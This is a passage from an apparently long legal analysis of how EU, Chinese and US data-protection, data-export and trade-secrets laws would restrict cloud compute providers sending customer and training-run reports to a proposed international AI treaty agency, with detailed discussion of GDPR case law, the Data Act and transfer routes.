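# Data-Protection and Data-Export Laws That Restrict Sending Cloud Customer Data to an International AI Agency

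## What a training-run report contains and which laws stand in its way

A compute provider is a company that rents out computing power, usually by running a cloud service or a data centre. Under several proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), these companies or their governments would report large training runs to a common international body. A training run is the process in which an AI model learns from data, and the usual measure of its size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A useful report has to identify the customer, so sending it moves names, addresses and contact details out of the country where the provider collected them. The European Union, China and the United States all restrict such transfers in some way. The international body does not exist yet, so the legal question concerns a hypothetical recipient. Statutes and cases settle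 part of that question, but there is no legal authority on a fair amount of the rest, because no court or regulator has had to decide it.

A training-run report is a compute provider's statement of who is training a large model on its machines and how much computing the run uses. The "national authority" is the government office in each country that might collect these reports and pass them on to the "agency", an international body that we assume a treaty creates.

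### What providers know and why governments might pool it

A provider knows who pays, which internet addresses the customer's staff log in from, and which chips the customer rents and for how long, but it may not know what the model is for. It can estimate the size of a training run by multiplying the number of chips by the operations each chip can do per second, the rental time in seconds, and the share of that capacity the customer used.

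Cloud providers know less about their customers' identities than one might expect. In 2021 the US Commerce Department asked what information providers collect before opening an account. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs US export controls, reports that respondents described no uniform set of data but said an email address and a payment method are normal. A provider can learn very little from an email address and a credit card about who owns the company behind the account.

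The case for pooling is that each provider sees only its own machines, and each government sees only the providers it can compel. Suppose a company wants to train a model above some treaty limit. It rents from providers in Ireland, Malaysia and Texas through subsidiaries with different names, and keeps each contract below the size that triggers a report. None of the three providers has reason to notice, but someone who held all three customer files, including the names of the subsidiaries' owners, might. The Bureau described a milder version of this problem in the American cloud industry, where malicious users move quickly to replacement servers and foreign resellers may not keep track of who their customers are.

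In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty based on this sort of checking. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI systems much smarter than people. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the US and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. To find the chips, governments would combine mandatory reporting with supply-chain tracking, intelligence work, power monitoring, inspections and whistleblowers.

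A longer text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book on the same danger. It would give the agency a conference of all member states, an executive council and a technical secretariat. The secretariat would have one division for verifying chip use and another for "Information Consolidation". Five of the council's fifteen seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council. China and Russia would therefore sit on the body that receives the reports, which matters a good deal under US law.

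The drafters also set 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, as the largest cluster that anyone could run unmonitored. They kept the number low partly to make it hard to spread a run over many small clusters. By their figures, an H100 does 990 trillion operations per second, so a customer running sixteen of them at half capacity, in two ordinary AI servers, could perform 10²² operations in about fifteen days and reach the monitored band. Thresholds like these would therefore put far more people into reports than the phrase "large training run" suggests.

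Scher and colleagues admit that verification "risks leaking sensitive information" and count that among the drawbacks of their plan. The If Anyone Builds It drafters write that they are "not well-versed in international law" and offer their treaty text as an illustration. Their definitions cover chips, clusters and training runs in some detail but omit personal data, customers and compute providers, so they wouldn't help a lawyer determine whether the treaty overrides a national ban on exporting data.

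In 2025, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten reviewed earlier ideas for agreements and proposed a conditional AI safety treaty. Under the treaty, a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of any developer above a computing threshold and could order a pause. Much of the sensitive material could then stay with institutes at home. An Oxford report from the same year, by Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues, studied how states could verify one another's compliance with several possible agreements. All of these works focus on whether states could check a deal, rather than on the narrower question for a provider's lawyer of whether data-transfer law allows the company to send the file.

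### The sample report

A proposed US rule is a useful guide to what such a file would contain. On 29 January 2024 the Bureau proposed requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model with capabilities that could help malicious cyber activity. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) reproduces the proposed regulation ("KYC" stands for "know your customer"). Section 7.308(d), which would have become part of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, lists the fields of a report.

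| Field | What the provider would enter |
|---|---|
| Name | Full legal name of a person, or every business name a company uses |
| Owners | The beneficial owners, including the ultimate one |
| Address | Home or business address; for a company, also its legal home and the place the training request came from |
| Payment | Card number, account number, transaction identifier, cryptocurrency wallet or similar |
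| Contact | Email address and telephone details |
| Access records | IP addresses used to reach or administer the account, with the date and time of each access |
| Size of the run | Estimated number of operations |
| Dates | Expected start and completion |
| Training practices | Including the model of the main accelerator, meaning the AI chip |
| Security practices | How the trained model's weights are stored and who can reach them |
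| Security incidents | Events in the last four years that exposed weights or source code, or did other serious damage |

The proposal defines a beneficial owner as an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or who owns or controls at least 25 per cent of it. At most four people can meet the 25 per cent test, but any number might have substantial control. The weights in the last two rows are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model.

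The access records are the most intrusive item on the list. A log of administrator logins can show when a particular engineer was at work, and roughly where, over many months. However, the Bureau tied this field to checking who owns or controls the account, so a provider could argue for sending much less than its full logs. The list includes little about the model itself, with no field for its intended use or its training data.

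Providers would have had to file within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. A foreign reseller of American cloud services would have had the same deadline to report to its US supplier, which would have had to file with the Commerce Department within 30 days of the transaction. A reseller in Frankfurt would therefore have been sending customer data to the United States before any international agency was involved.

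Some companies anticipated this problem in the 2021 consultation and asked that any processing of customer data be consistent with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, or with California's privacy statute. The Bureau replied in one sentence that it had tried to keep the rule consistent with national and international obligations, because the information was either unprotected or exempt. Most of the problem is determining which fields are unprotected and which are exempt, and the Bureau did not specify this in that reply.

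The proposal appears to have stalled. A March 2025 copy of AGORA lists it as proposed and not enacted. By then President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order that called for the training-run reports, though the customer-identification part of the proposal rests on a separate order from January 2021. The list of fields is still useful because it shows what one government thought it would need to know.

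The proposed rule did not apply where the customer and all its owners were US persons. An agency that checks a treaty would want reports on domestic customers as well, since a government's rivals worry about its own companies. The sample report from here on therefore keeps the Bureau's fields but applies them to every customer.

### What data centres must now find out

The United States has since taken a different approach to obtaining some of the same information. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to export controls, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips located in a third country even if nobody could lawfully ship those chips to it.

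The Bureau of Industry and Security's interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, narrows that gap. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies with their head office in Macau or Country Group D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo, including China), or to companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. A data centre that already has its chips also needs a licence if it starts serving such companies on that scale, and one that was serving them before the rule has 90 days to obtain it.

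"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, an export-control measure of chip power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 counts for 15,840 units, so the threshold is about 758 H100s. At half capacity, that many chips would complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about a month. The count covers a single data centre or several that share work over a network, so an operator with many sites may have to add up what one group of customers uses across all of them.

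To comply with the rule, a data centre has to know where each large customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, and how much computing they receive in total. The Bureau also expects "robust due diligence" on direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed places. The customer's use of the chips matters too, because commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt. Not asking is a poor defence, because US export-control law counts awareness of a high probability that something is true as knowledge of it.

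The Bureau's summary describes this as a duty to find out, with no general duty to report every customer. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), the rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the US if they file monthly reports. Morrison Foerster says that whoever exports or transfers the chips must file these reports. Under a separate US rule in the Federal Register, licences for chip exports to China are conditional on the final recipient running rigorous know-your-customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access.

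Data centres well outside the United States will build up files on who owns their customers because American law gives them reason to. A treaty agency would ask for these files, but they are subject to the privacy and security laws of the country where the data centre is located, and the American rule does not loosen those laws.

### Two invented volumes

Some of these laws depend on how many people a transfer covers, so the two numbers below are for testing them. Both are invented for illustration.

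The smaller volume is 400 training-run reports a year, each naming five people, or 2,000 in total if nobody appears twice. Five is plausible for one corporate customer, which might have three owners, someone who handles the bills, and an engineer who administers the account. With a threshold as low as 10²² operations, the true number of reports could be many times higher.

The larger volume is a full customer register of 2 million accounts. An agency might ask for it to check the reports, since a list of declared runs cannot reveal an undeclared one, but a register might show that six small accounts have the same owner. The 2024 proposal would have created registers of roughly this kind for foreign customers. Providers would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses before opening an account, and keep them for at least two years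 after the account closed or the customer last used it. They would also have needed safeguards against sharing those records with third parties, except where sharing was lawful or consistent with the rule. An international agency would have been a third party and would have needed its own legal basis.

Nearly everyone in the register has nothing to do with training large models. That makes the register much harder to defend than the 400 reports, whatever the legal test.

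### Three routes to the agency

The same report can reach the agency in different ways, and the choice changes who is legally responsible for the export.

The provider, say a company in Frankfurt, could fill in the report and upload it directly to the agency's server. This is quick, and no government can edit the report on the way, which would reassure a suspicious treaty partner. But the company is then the exporter, and it risks fines and lawsuits at home if the transfer is found unlawful.

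Alternatively, the provider can file with its national authority, much as US providers would have filed with the Commerce Department, and the authority forwards the report. The provider's filing can then stay inside the country, and the government makes the transfer to the international organisation. Governments have more legal means to arrange such a transfer than companies do. However, a report that has passed through the other side's ministry is weaker evidence than one sent directly. This matters in the low-trust setting that Scher and colleagues assume, where each side must be able to verify compliance to its own satisfaction.

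The file could instead stay where it is, and the agency's staff could read it on a terminal in the provider's or the national authority's office, somewhat as nuclear inspectors examine records at a plant. The If Anyone Builds It draft already allows visits if a majority of the executive council approves a challenge inspection. This may partly avoid export law, but the staff would have to be physically present, because regulators in both the EU and China treat remote access from abroad as an export of the data. Even then, inspectors would take notes home and be expected to tell headquarters what they saw.

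### Three kinds of legal barrier

Privacy law covers personal data, which EU law defines as information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. In a training-run report, this would likely include the owner's name and the engineer's login times. The GDPR allows such data to leave the EU only on one of a fixed set of legal grounds, whether it goes to another country or to an international organisation. China's Personal Information Protection Law also sets conditions for sending personal information abroad. The United States has no comparable general federal privacy statute, so an American provider's difficulties come mostly from other kinds of law.

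National-security limits on data exports protect the state, and the consent of the people named in the data does not lift them. China restricts the export of "important data", meaning data whose leak or misuse could harm national security, the economy, social stability or public health and safety. Such data must pass a security assessment by the country's cyberspace regulator before it leaves, even if it mentions no one. A figure for how much computing a sensitive customer uses could conceivably qualify. The US Justice Department's bulk data rule, in force since April 2025, bars or restricts deals that would give certain sensitive data on Americans to six countries of concern (China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela) or to "covered persons", the people and companies it treats as tied to them. For most of that data, the rule applies only above set volumes. A rule like this would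 complicate sending data to an agency with Chinese and Russian members, and perhaps Chinese and Russian staff.

Other laws, which lawyers often call blocking statutes, restrict responses to foreign authorities' demands for data. Article 48 of the GDPR says that a foreign court's judgment or a foreign administrative authority's order to hand over personal data can be recognised or enforced only if it is based on an international agreement, though the regulation's other grounds for transfer remain available. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. Neither article mentions international agencies, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether a demand from one would count. Unless its own government had settled the matter beforehand, a provider that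 received such a demand would have to guess, risking a penalty at home if it complied and a breach of a treaty obligation if it refused.

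## Sorting the report's fields under EU law

A provider in Frankfurt that had to file the sample report would first mark which fields contain personal data, because the GDPR's limits on sending data abroad apply only to those. An owner's name and a chip model are easy to sort. The harder fields are those that describe a company but can be traced to a person, and those that replace a name with a code.

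### The definition and the exclusion for companies

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company or other legal person. The article lists names, identification numbers, location data and online identifiers as examples of what can identify someone. It sets no minimum quantity, so even one engineer's name in a report is personal data.

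Information is personal data only if it relates to a person. In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam wanted to see his script. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them, and that the examiner's comments related to both Nowak and the examiner. Any one of these links is enough, as the Court confirmed in *EDPS v SRB* (2025; reproduced in the legal database Lexploria).

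The same figure can therefore be personal data in one report and not in another. If a company with 300 staff runs 10²⁴ operations, the number relates to the company. If a doctoral student runs them on chips she rents with her own card, the number is personal data because it describes what she did.

Under Recital 14 of the GDPR, the regulation does not cover data about legal persons, including a company's name, legal form and contact details. (A recital is an explanatory paragraph at the start of an EU law, which guides courts but does not bind them by itself.) A German limited company's name, registered office and switchboard number would fall outside the regulation, as would much of any report on a corporate customer.

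### People behind the company

Business contact details can be personal data, though providers sometimes assume they are only business information. In April 2025, in a Czech case about who had signed the health ministry's contracts for Covid tests (C-710/23), the CJEU held that the name, signature and contact details of someone who represents a company are personal data, even if the only reason to disclose them is to show who may act for the company. So the name of a customer's head of infrastructure is personal data, as are her direct line and a work email address with her name in it. A general billing address is company information. An address for "the CTO" is less clear, but a company usually has only one CTO and often names her on its website, so a careful provider would treat that address as personal data.

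Beneficial owners are individuals under the Bureau of Industry and Security's own definition, so this field is one of the simplest to classify as personal data. In *WM and Sovim* (2022), the CJEU struck down an EU rule that opened registers of beneficial owners to the general public, because it seriously interfered with the owners' rights to privacy and data protection. A confidential filing with an agency is a much smaller intrusion, so the judgment doesn't rule one out, but a provider can no longer argue that ownership is a purely corporate fact. Nor can it rely on the owner's name already being public. In *Manni* (2017), the Court treated an Italian businessman's entry in the companies register as his personal data, although it was public and concerned his work. The holding companies that often sit between a customer and its owners are legal persons, so their names are company data.

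A sole trader's business is not a separate legal person, so her trading name, address, payment details and computing use all relate to her as an individual. The provider therefore cannot rely on recital 14 of the GDPR, which excludes data about legal persons.

Companies named after a person are harder to classify. In *Volker und Markus Schecke* (2010), a case about the publication of farm subsidies, one claimant was a German farming partnership with its partners' names in its title. The Court held that a legal person can invoke the data-protection right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but only as far as its official title identifies natural persons. This is hard to square with recital 14 of the GDPR, which lists a company's name among the things the regulation doesn't cover. The most likely reconciliation depends on what the data reveal about the people named. The sum paid to a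 two-partner farm revealed something about the partners' income, whereas the size of a training run at a 200-person company reveals very little about the founder it is named after. If a firm has one owner and no staff, the Frankfurt provider should assume that the whole report is about the owner. Courts do not seem to have drawn this line for computing records.

The address and payment fields divide in the same way. A registered office is company data, but founders of very small companies often use their home address. A company's bank account details are company data, but a corporate card usually carries an employee's name. A cryptocurrency wallet address is only a string of characters, but anyone who can match an individual's wallet to an exchange's customer records can identify the owner.

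### IP addresses and login times

An IP address identifies a device or network on the internet without naming anyone. Whether it is personal data depends on who could connect it to a user. The leading case is *Breyer* (C-582/14), decided in October 2016. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected to federal government websites storing visitors' IP addresses and the time of each visit. His address was dynamic, meaning that his internet provider changed it with each connection. The government could not identify him from its own logs, but his provider could.

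The CJEU held that a dynamic IP address is personal data for a website operator that has legal means of obtaining the subscriber's identity. German law did not let the internet provider give the subscriber's name directly to the operator. After a cyberattack, however, the operator could go to the competent authority, which could get the name from the provider and prosecute. The CJEU held that this was enough, provided the German court confirmed that the channel existed. The test, now in recital 26 of the GDPR, is whether anyone has means "reasonably likely" to be used to identify the person, taking account of cost, time and available technology. A means fails the test if the law prohibits it, or if it takes so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant.

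A compute provider can identify people far more easily than the German government could. It can match an IP address and login time to an account's user name, which often contains the engineer's real name. In *Worten* (2013), the CJEU held that a Portuguese retailer's record of when each worker started and stopped work was personal data. Several months of administrator logins are close to such a record.

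Some access records may not be personal data. Logins by an automated script every ten minutes don't reveal anyone's movements, and an IP address shared by a whole office reveals little about any one person there. But the Bureau's proposal asked for the date and time of each access, which can make a person easy to identify if, for example, they are the only one who logs in from that office at 3 a.m.

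In *EDPS v SRB* the Court called IP addresses "impersonal" data that can become personal when held by someone who can identify the user. Stalla-Bourdillon (2025), in *Between Nuance and Caution*, thinks the word may cause confusion, because IP addresses often relate to people through the purpose they are used for. Her point applies to training-run reports because the Bureau wanted the addresses to check who owns or controls the account.

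### Codes in place of names

A provider could send codes instead of names and keep the list that matches codes to people. EU law calls this pseudonymisation. *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P), which the CJEU decided on 4 September 2025, is the main authority on whether a recipient without the list still receives personal data.

In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, placed the Spanish bank Banco Popular under resolution, a procedure used instead of ordinary insolvency. It later invited the former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they deserved compensation. According to *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection* (Chiara, 2025), 2,855 people sent 23,822 comments, each with a random 33-character code. The SRB sorted the comments, merged duplicates and sent 1,104 of them to the accounting firm Deloitte, with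 the codes but without the names, and only the SRB could match the codes to the names.

Some participants complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, found that Deloitte had received personal data and that the SRB should have disclosed this. The SRB argued that the comments were not personal data for Deloitte and won in the EU's lower court in 2023, but the EDPS appealed. The case arose under the data-protection regulation for EU institutions, but the CJEU noted that the regulation's definition of personal data is essentially identical to the GDPR's and must be read the same way.

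The Court held that coded data are not necessarily personal for everyone just because someone has the key. It rejected the EDPS's argument that they are, which the European Data Protection Board, the body that brings together the national regulators, had supported. The Board had warned that rejecting the argument would let organisations publish coded data or send them to other countries without restriction. The legal test is which means of identification are reasonably likely to be used, and it would have little purpose if the existence of a key always decided the answer. Depending on the circumstances, coding can stop outsiders from identifying anyone, and then the data are not personal for them. The sender cannot assume this result, however, because the existence of the key also means that coded data are not always anonymous.

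Chiara draws four conditions from the judgment. The sender's safeguards must actually prevent anyone from linking the data to a person, and the recipient must be unable to lift them. The recipient must also have no other way to identify the person, such as cross-checking with other data, and must not pass the data to anyone who could identify the person. According to Stalla-Bourdillon, whoever claims that the data are anonymous seems to bear the burden of showing that re-identification can reasonably be ruled out.

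The SRB still lost on the duty to inform. According to the Court's press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), that duty belongs to the relationship between the organisation that collects the data and the people concerned, so the Court judged it from the SRB's viewpoint at the time of collection, when the SRB knew who the people were. The Court set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back. The Frankfurt provider's privacy notice should therefore normally mention the agency as a recipient, even if the agency could never identify any of the engineers. The GDPR makes an exception when the data came from someone other than the person concerned and a law expressly requires the disclosure and protects that person's interests. Owners' names usually meet the first of these conditions because they come from the customer company.

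The judgment did not decide whether sending coded data abroad is a restricted transfer, because Deloitte's location was not at issue. Stalla-Bourdillon argues that it isn't one if the data are anonymous for the recipient, even though they stay personal for the sender. The Court's wording gives her some support. The Court treats people as identifiable "as regards both that transfer and any subsequent processing" where the recipient may be able to re-identify them, which suggests that the transfer's status depends on what the recipient can do. A regulator could reply that the export rules, like the duty to inform, bind the sender and so should be applied from the sender's viewpoint. Stalla-Bourdillon's argument seems good enough to put to a regulator, but it would be risky for a provider to rely on it before getting an answer.

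### An agency that could ask for the names

Suppose the agency receives a report on customer 0417, which has owner A and administrator B. The German national authority keeps the list of names, and the treaty lets the agency ask for them when a report looks suspicious.

This is very close to *Breyer*. In both cases, someone holds a record with no name on it, an authority can get the name, and there is a legal procedure for asking. If anything, the agency has a weaker case for denying that it can identify people. The German websites could start the procedure only after a cyberattack, whereas the agency would follow up suspicious customers as part of its ordinary work.

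*IAB Europe* (2024) supports the same conclusion. IAB Europe, an advertising industry association, had designed a string of characters that records a web user's consent choices. It could not see its members' data or match the strings to users by itself, but its members had to give it identifying information on request. The CJEU held that its need for outside help did not stop the string from being personal data. An agency whose member states must answer its questions is in much the same position.

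A treaty could weaken the agency's right to names by letting states refuse its requests. Governments could then argue that the agency is unlikely to get names in practice. But they would be signing the treaty to catch hidden training runs, and they can hardly tell privacy regulators that the agency won't get names while assuring treaty partners that it will when it matters.

Alternatively, the treaty could forbid the agency to seek names and forbid states to supply them. This would make it much easier to argue that the risk of identification is insignificant, since the Court accepted in *EDPS v SRB* that it can be where the law prohibits identification. But the agency could still identify people from other information it holds. In *OC v Commission* (2024), the EU's anti-fraud office had issued a press release about a Greek researcher that didn't name her but gave details such as her nationality,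 her father's occupation and the size of her grant. The Court held that readers could identify her from these details. An agency that tracks chip shipments and knows the location of a large cluster could probably work out which company customer 0417 is. If the report adds that owner A holds 60 per cent of that company, a corporate register may show who A is.

If Germany sat on the executive council that the If Anyone Builds It draft proposes, German officials who read the report could decode it with their own list. In *Scania* (2023), the CJEU held that vehicle identification numbers can be personal data for a recipient who can identify the vehicle's owner and, indirectly, for the organisation that supplied them. By that reasoning, sharing reports with such members could make the data personal for the agency too, even if its own staff could identify no one.

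When a code stands only for a company, *EDPS v SRB* hardly matters. If customer 0417 is a large company and the report contains no owners, contacts or logins, the agency can decode the number and identify the company without holding any personal data. But the dispute over codes matters for fields that describe people, and for customers so small that the company and the person are nearly the same. For those, it is sensible to assume that an agency with any working right to ask for names receives personal data.

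### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. The information would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person.

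The change would have made little difference to an agency that can ask for names, since it has the means to identify people. It would have helped an agency that cannot ask for names but shares coded reports with member states that hold the lists. The proposal would have removed the indirect link from *Scania*, so sharing the reports would not have made the data personal for the agency. It would still have been open to argument whose viewpoint governs an export from the EU, because the Frankfurt provider can always identify its own customers.

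Member states have since rejected the new definition. A draft of 20 February 2026 already left it out, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. By May, the governments' compromise text had dropped three of the Commission's four principal GDPR reforms, including this one (Truth on the Market, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, 2026). The Council, which represents the member states' governments, announced its negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White (2026) reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the position keeps the existing definition, and quotes the head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, as saying the Commission's version "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data."

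The European Parliament has yet to agree its position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February 2027. Negotiations between the institutions can start only after that. Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian member and one of the Parliament's lead drafters, opposes amending the definition, according to *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (Tar, 2026). The Commission's text could still come back in the negotiations, but with the Council and a lead drafter opposed, a provider should plan on the present definition.

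The Council's additions may matter more. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) describes new wording on pseudonymisation and on when someone counts as identifiable, and Rudl adds that the European Data Protection Board would supply technical and legal guidance. An agency could learn from that guidance which safeguards make its codes untraceable, which the CJEU has left to be decided case by case.

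### Figures about the machines

The remaining fields describe the training run and the security around it. For a corporate customer, the number of operations, the dates and the chip model are normally non-personal data, which EU law defines as any data that are not personal.

Free-text fields need more care because they can contain personal data. In the security field, a provider must say who can reach the model's weights, and could answer with a job title or with six names. The incident field covers events that exposed weights or source code, so a provider might use it to accuse a particular employee of theft. That accusation would be personal data, and possibly data about a criminal offence. Under Article 10 of the GDPR, an organisation may process criminal-offence data only under the control of official authority or where a law with proper safeguards allows it.

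Putting personal and non-personal data in one file doesn't change the legal status of either. The EU Data Act, a regulation on access to and sharing of data that has applied since September 2025, leaves the GDPR intact. Its text on EUR-Lex requires a valid GDPR basis for any processing of personal data under the act, and also covers mixed datasets. The Commission's guidance, republished by Diritto Bancario as *FAQ Data Act* (2026), likewise treats the GDPR as fully applicable to personal data. A provider therefore can't avoid the GDPR by listing an engineer's name alongside chip counts. If it can separate the name from the rest, however, the chip counts don't need a GDPR ground to leave the EU.

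They may still be confidential. A competitor that knew how much computing a company was using, and from what date, could estimate when to expect its next model. Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Disclosure without the holder's consent can be unlawful, but the directive permits disclosures that EU or national law requires or allows. Cloud contracts also usually contain confidentiality clauses.

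### Article 32 of the Data Act

Article 32 of the Data Act makes these confidentiality rules more important. Its first paragraph, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 7 (Art. 32)*, requires cloud providers to put technical, organisational and legal safeguards in place to protect non-personal data in the EU from "international and third-country governmental access and transfer". The duty applies only where access or transfer would conflict with EU law or the law of the member state concerned. Article 32 does not itself make data confidential, so a provider has to find the conflict in another law, such as trade-secrets law.

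The next paragraph covers orders from courts and administrative authorities in third countries, meaning countries outside the EU. An order requiring a provider to hand over such data has legal effect in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement between the third country and the EU or a member state. If there is no agreement and obeying would risk a conflict with European law, the provider may comply only if the foreign legal system requires the order to be specific, reasoned and proportionate. A court there must also be able to review the provider's objection and take account of the interests that European law protects. Even then, the provider should hand over only the minimum. It should also tell the customer first, unless a law-enforcement request needs temporary secrecy.

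In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur offers support to companies that receive a request from a third-country authority and need the relevant government body's opinion on whether the conditions are met (*International governmental access to data*).

The act covers only some compute providers. It defines a data processing service as one that gives customers on-demand network access to a shared pool of computing resources. An ordinary cloud company that rents out AI chips clearly meets this definition, but a landlord that supplies a building, power and cooling does not. A company that leases one whole cluster to one customer for two years could argue that the pool isn't shared.

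It is less clear whether the article covers a provider's own account and usage records. The scope clause supports a broad reading. In the version in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)68*, the chapter covers "any non-personal data" that cloud providers hold in the EU, with no requirement that a customer uploaded it. But the chapter mainly responds to the fear that foreign governments will read what European customers store in the cloud, and the duty to warn a customer concerns requests for "its data". A provider could argue that its bills and its estimate of a run's size are its own data. The broad reading seems better, because the wording is plain and usage records, like stored files, can reveal a customer's secrets. A provider also takes on little burden by assuming that it is covered, since the article has no effect unless there is a conflict with some other law.

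It is unclear whether the same article covers an international agency. An agency is neither a third-country court nor a third-country authority, so the rules on foreign orders don't apply to its requests. The duty to prevent "international and third-country governmental access" might apply. If "international" adds something to "third-country", it presumably covers international bodies. But it may only mean that the access crosses a border. The GDPR suggests this narrower reading, because EU legislators named international organisations there when they wanted to regulate transfers to them. There appears to be no ruling either way.

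On the broader reading, the provider would have to guard against the agency's access, but the provision that recognises international agreements would not strictly apply, because it requires an agreement with "the requesting third country" and the agency is not a country. The arrangement could still work because the provider's duty applies only where disclosure would conflict with EU or member-state law. An agreement that the EU concludes binds the member states and becomes part of EU law, so a disclosure that a valid treaty requires would not ordinarily conflict with EU law. If Germany joined without the EU, a German law requiring the reports would remove the conflict with German law and bring most disclosures within the exception in the Trade Secrets Directive. If neither joined and the agency wrote to the Frankfurt provider, the provider would have no such protection and should refuse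 to send a customer's secrets without the customer's consent.

Filing through the national authority avoids most of this, because the provider then reports to its own government and Article 32 binds providers, not the authority that forwards the file. Letting agency staff read the records on a terminal in Frankfurt doesn't avoid it, because the article covers access as well as transfer. If the Commerce Department of the US, as another treaty member, ordered a Frankfurt cloud provider to hand over non-personal usage data, the order would come from a third-country authority and would have legal effect only under an agreement between the US and the EU or Germany. The treaty that sets up the agency could be that agreement if it gave member states the right to demand this data, but not if it only required reports to the agency.

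The table assumes that the provider falls under the Data Act and that the agency can ask a member state for names. Fields marked "GDPR" can be transferred only on one of that regulation's legal grounds. For fields marked "Article 32," the provider must check for a conflict, mostly with trade-secrets law, before it gives the agency access. This label cautiously assumes that the article covers the provider's own records and applies to access by an international body.

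| Field | Status under EU law | Law that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Personal for an individual or sole trader; company data for most companies; uncertain for a small firm named after its owner | GDPR for individuals; otherwise Article 32 |
| Owners | Personal for beneficial owners, even under a code; company data for holding companies | GDPR for owners; Article 32 for holding companies |
| Address | Personal for a home; company data for a registered office, with doubt if it is also the founder's home | GDPR for homes; otherwise Article 32 |
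| Payment | Personal for an individual's card, account or wallet and for a card in an employee's name; company data for a company's account | GDPR or Article 32, depending on the holder |
| Contact | Personal for a named contact, direct line or work email address with a name in it; company data for a switchboard or general mailbox | GDPR for people; otherwise Article 32 |
| Access records | Usually personal, since login times and IP addresses lead to individual staff; possibly not for automated logins | GDPR, unless the provider can show that no person is identifiable |
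| Size of the run | Non-personal for a company; personal for an individual customer | Article 32; GDPR for individuals |
| Dates | Same as the size of the run | Article 32; GDPR for individuals |
| Training practices | Non-personal for a company, including the chip model | Article 32; GDPR for individuals |
| Security practices | Non-personal unless the entry identifies people who can reach the weights | Article 32; GDPR for any such people |
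| Security incidents | Non-personal unless the entry identifies someone | Article 32; GDPR for anyone identifiable, with Article 10 if it concerns an offence |

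## Choosing a lawful route from the EU to an international organisation

The fields that describe people, such as owners' names and login times, can leave the EU only under Chapter V of the GDPR (Articles 44 to 50). The sender first has to establish whether it is making a transfer at all, and whether European law lets it disclose the data. The simplest ground for a transfer is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country or international organisation protects personal data to a level essentially equivalent to the EU's. Without one, the sender has to arrange safeguards with the recipient. If that fails, it may be able to use one of a short list of exceptions.

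### What counts as a transfer

The GDPR does not define a transfer, so the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) set out a test in its *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023). Under this test, an exporter subject to the GDPR makes a transfer when it sends personal data, or makes them available, to a separate organisation that is either in a country outside the EU or an international organisation. An international organisation includes any body that two or more countries set up by agreement, so a treaty agency would qualify.

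The agency would qualify even if its offices were in Vienna. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objected that the EDPB's draft guidelines made international organisations look like foreign companies, which can be subject to the GDPR. It argued that such organisations are in effect their own jurisdiction wherever they are, because their immunities prevent anyone from enforcing the regulation against them. The final guidelines use almost exactly the ICRC's wording for this part of the test.

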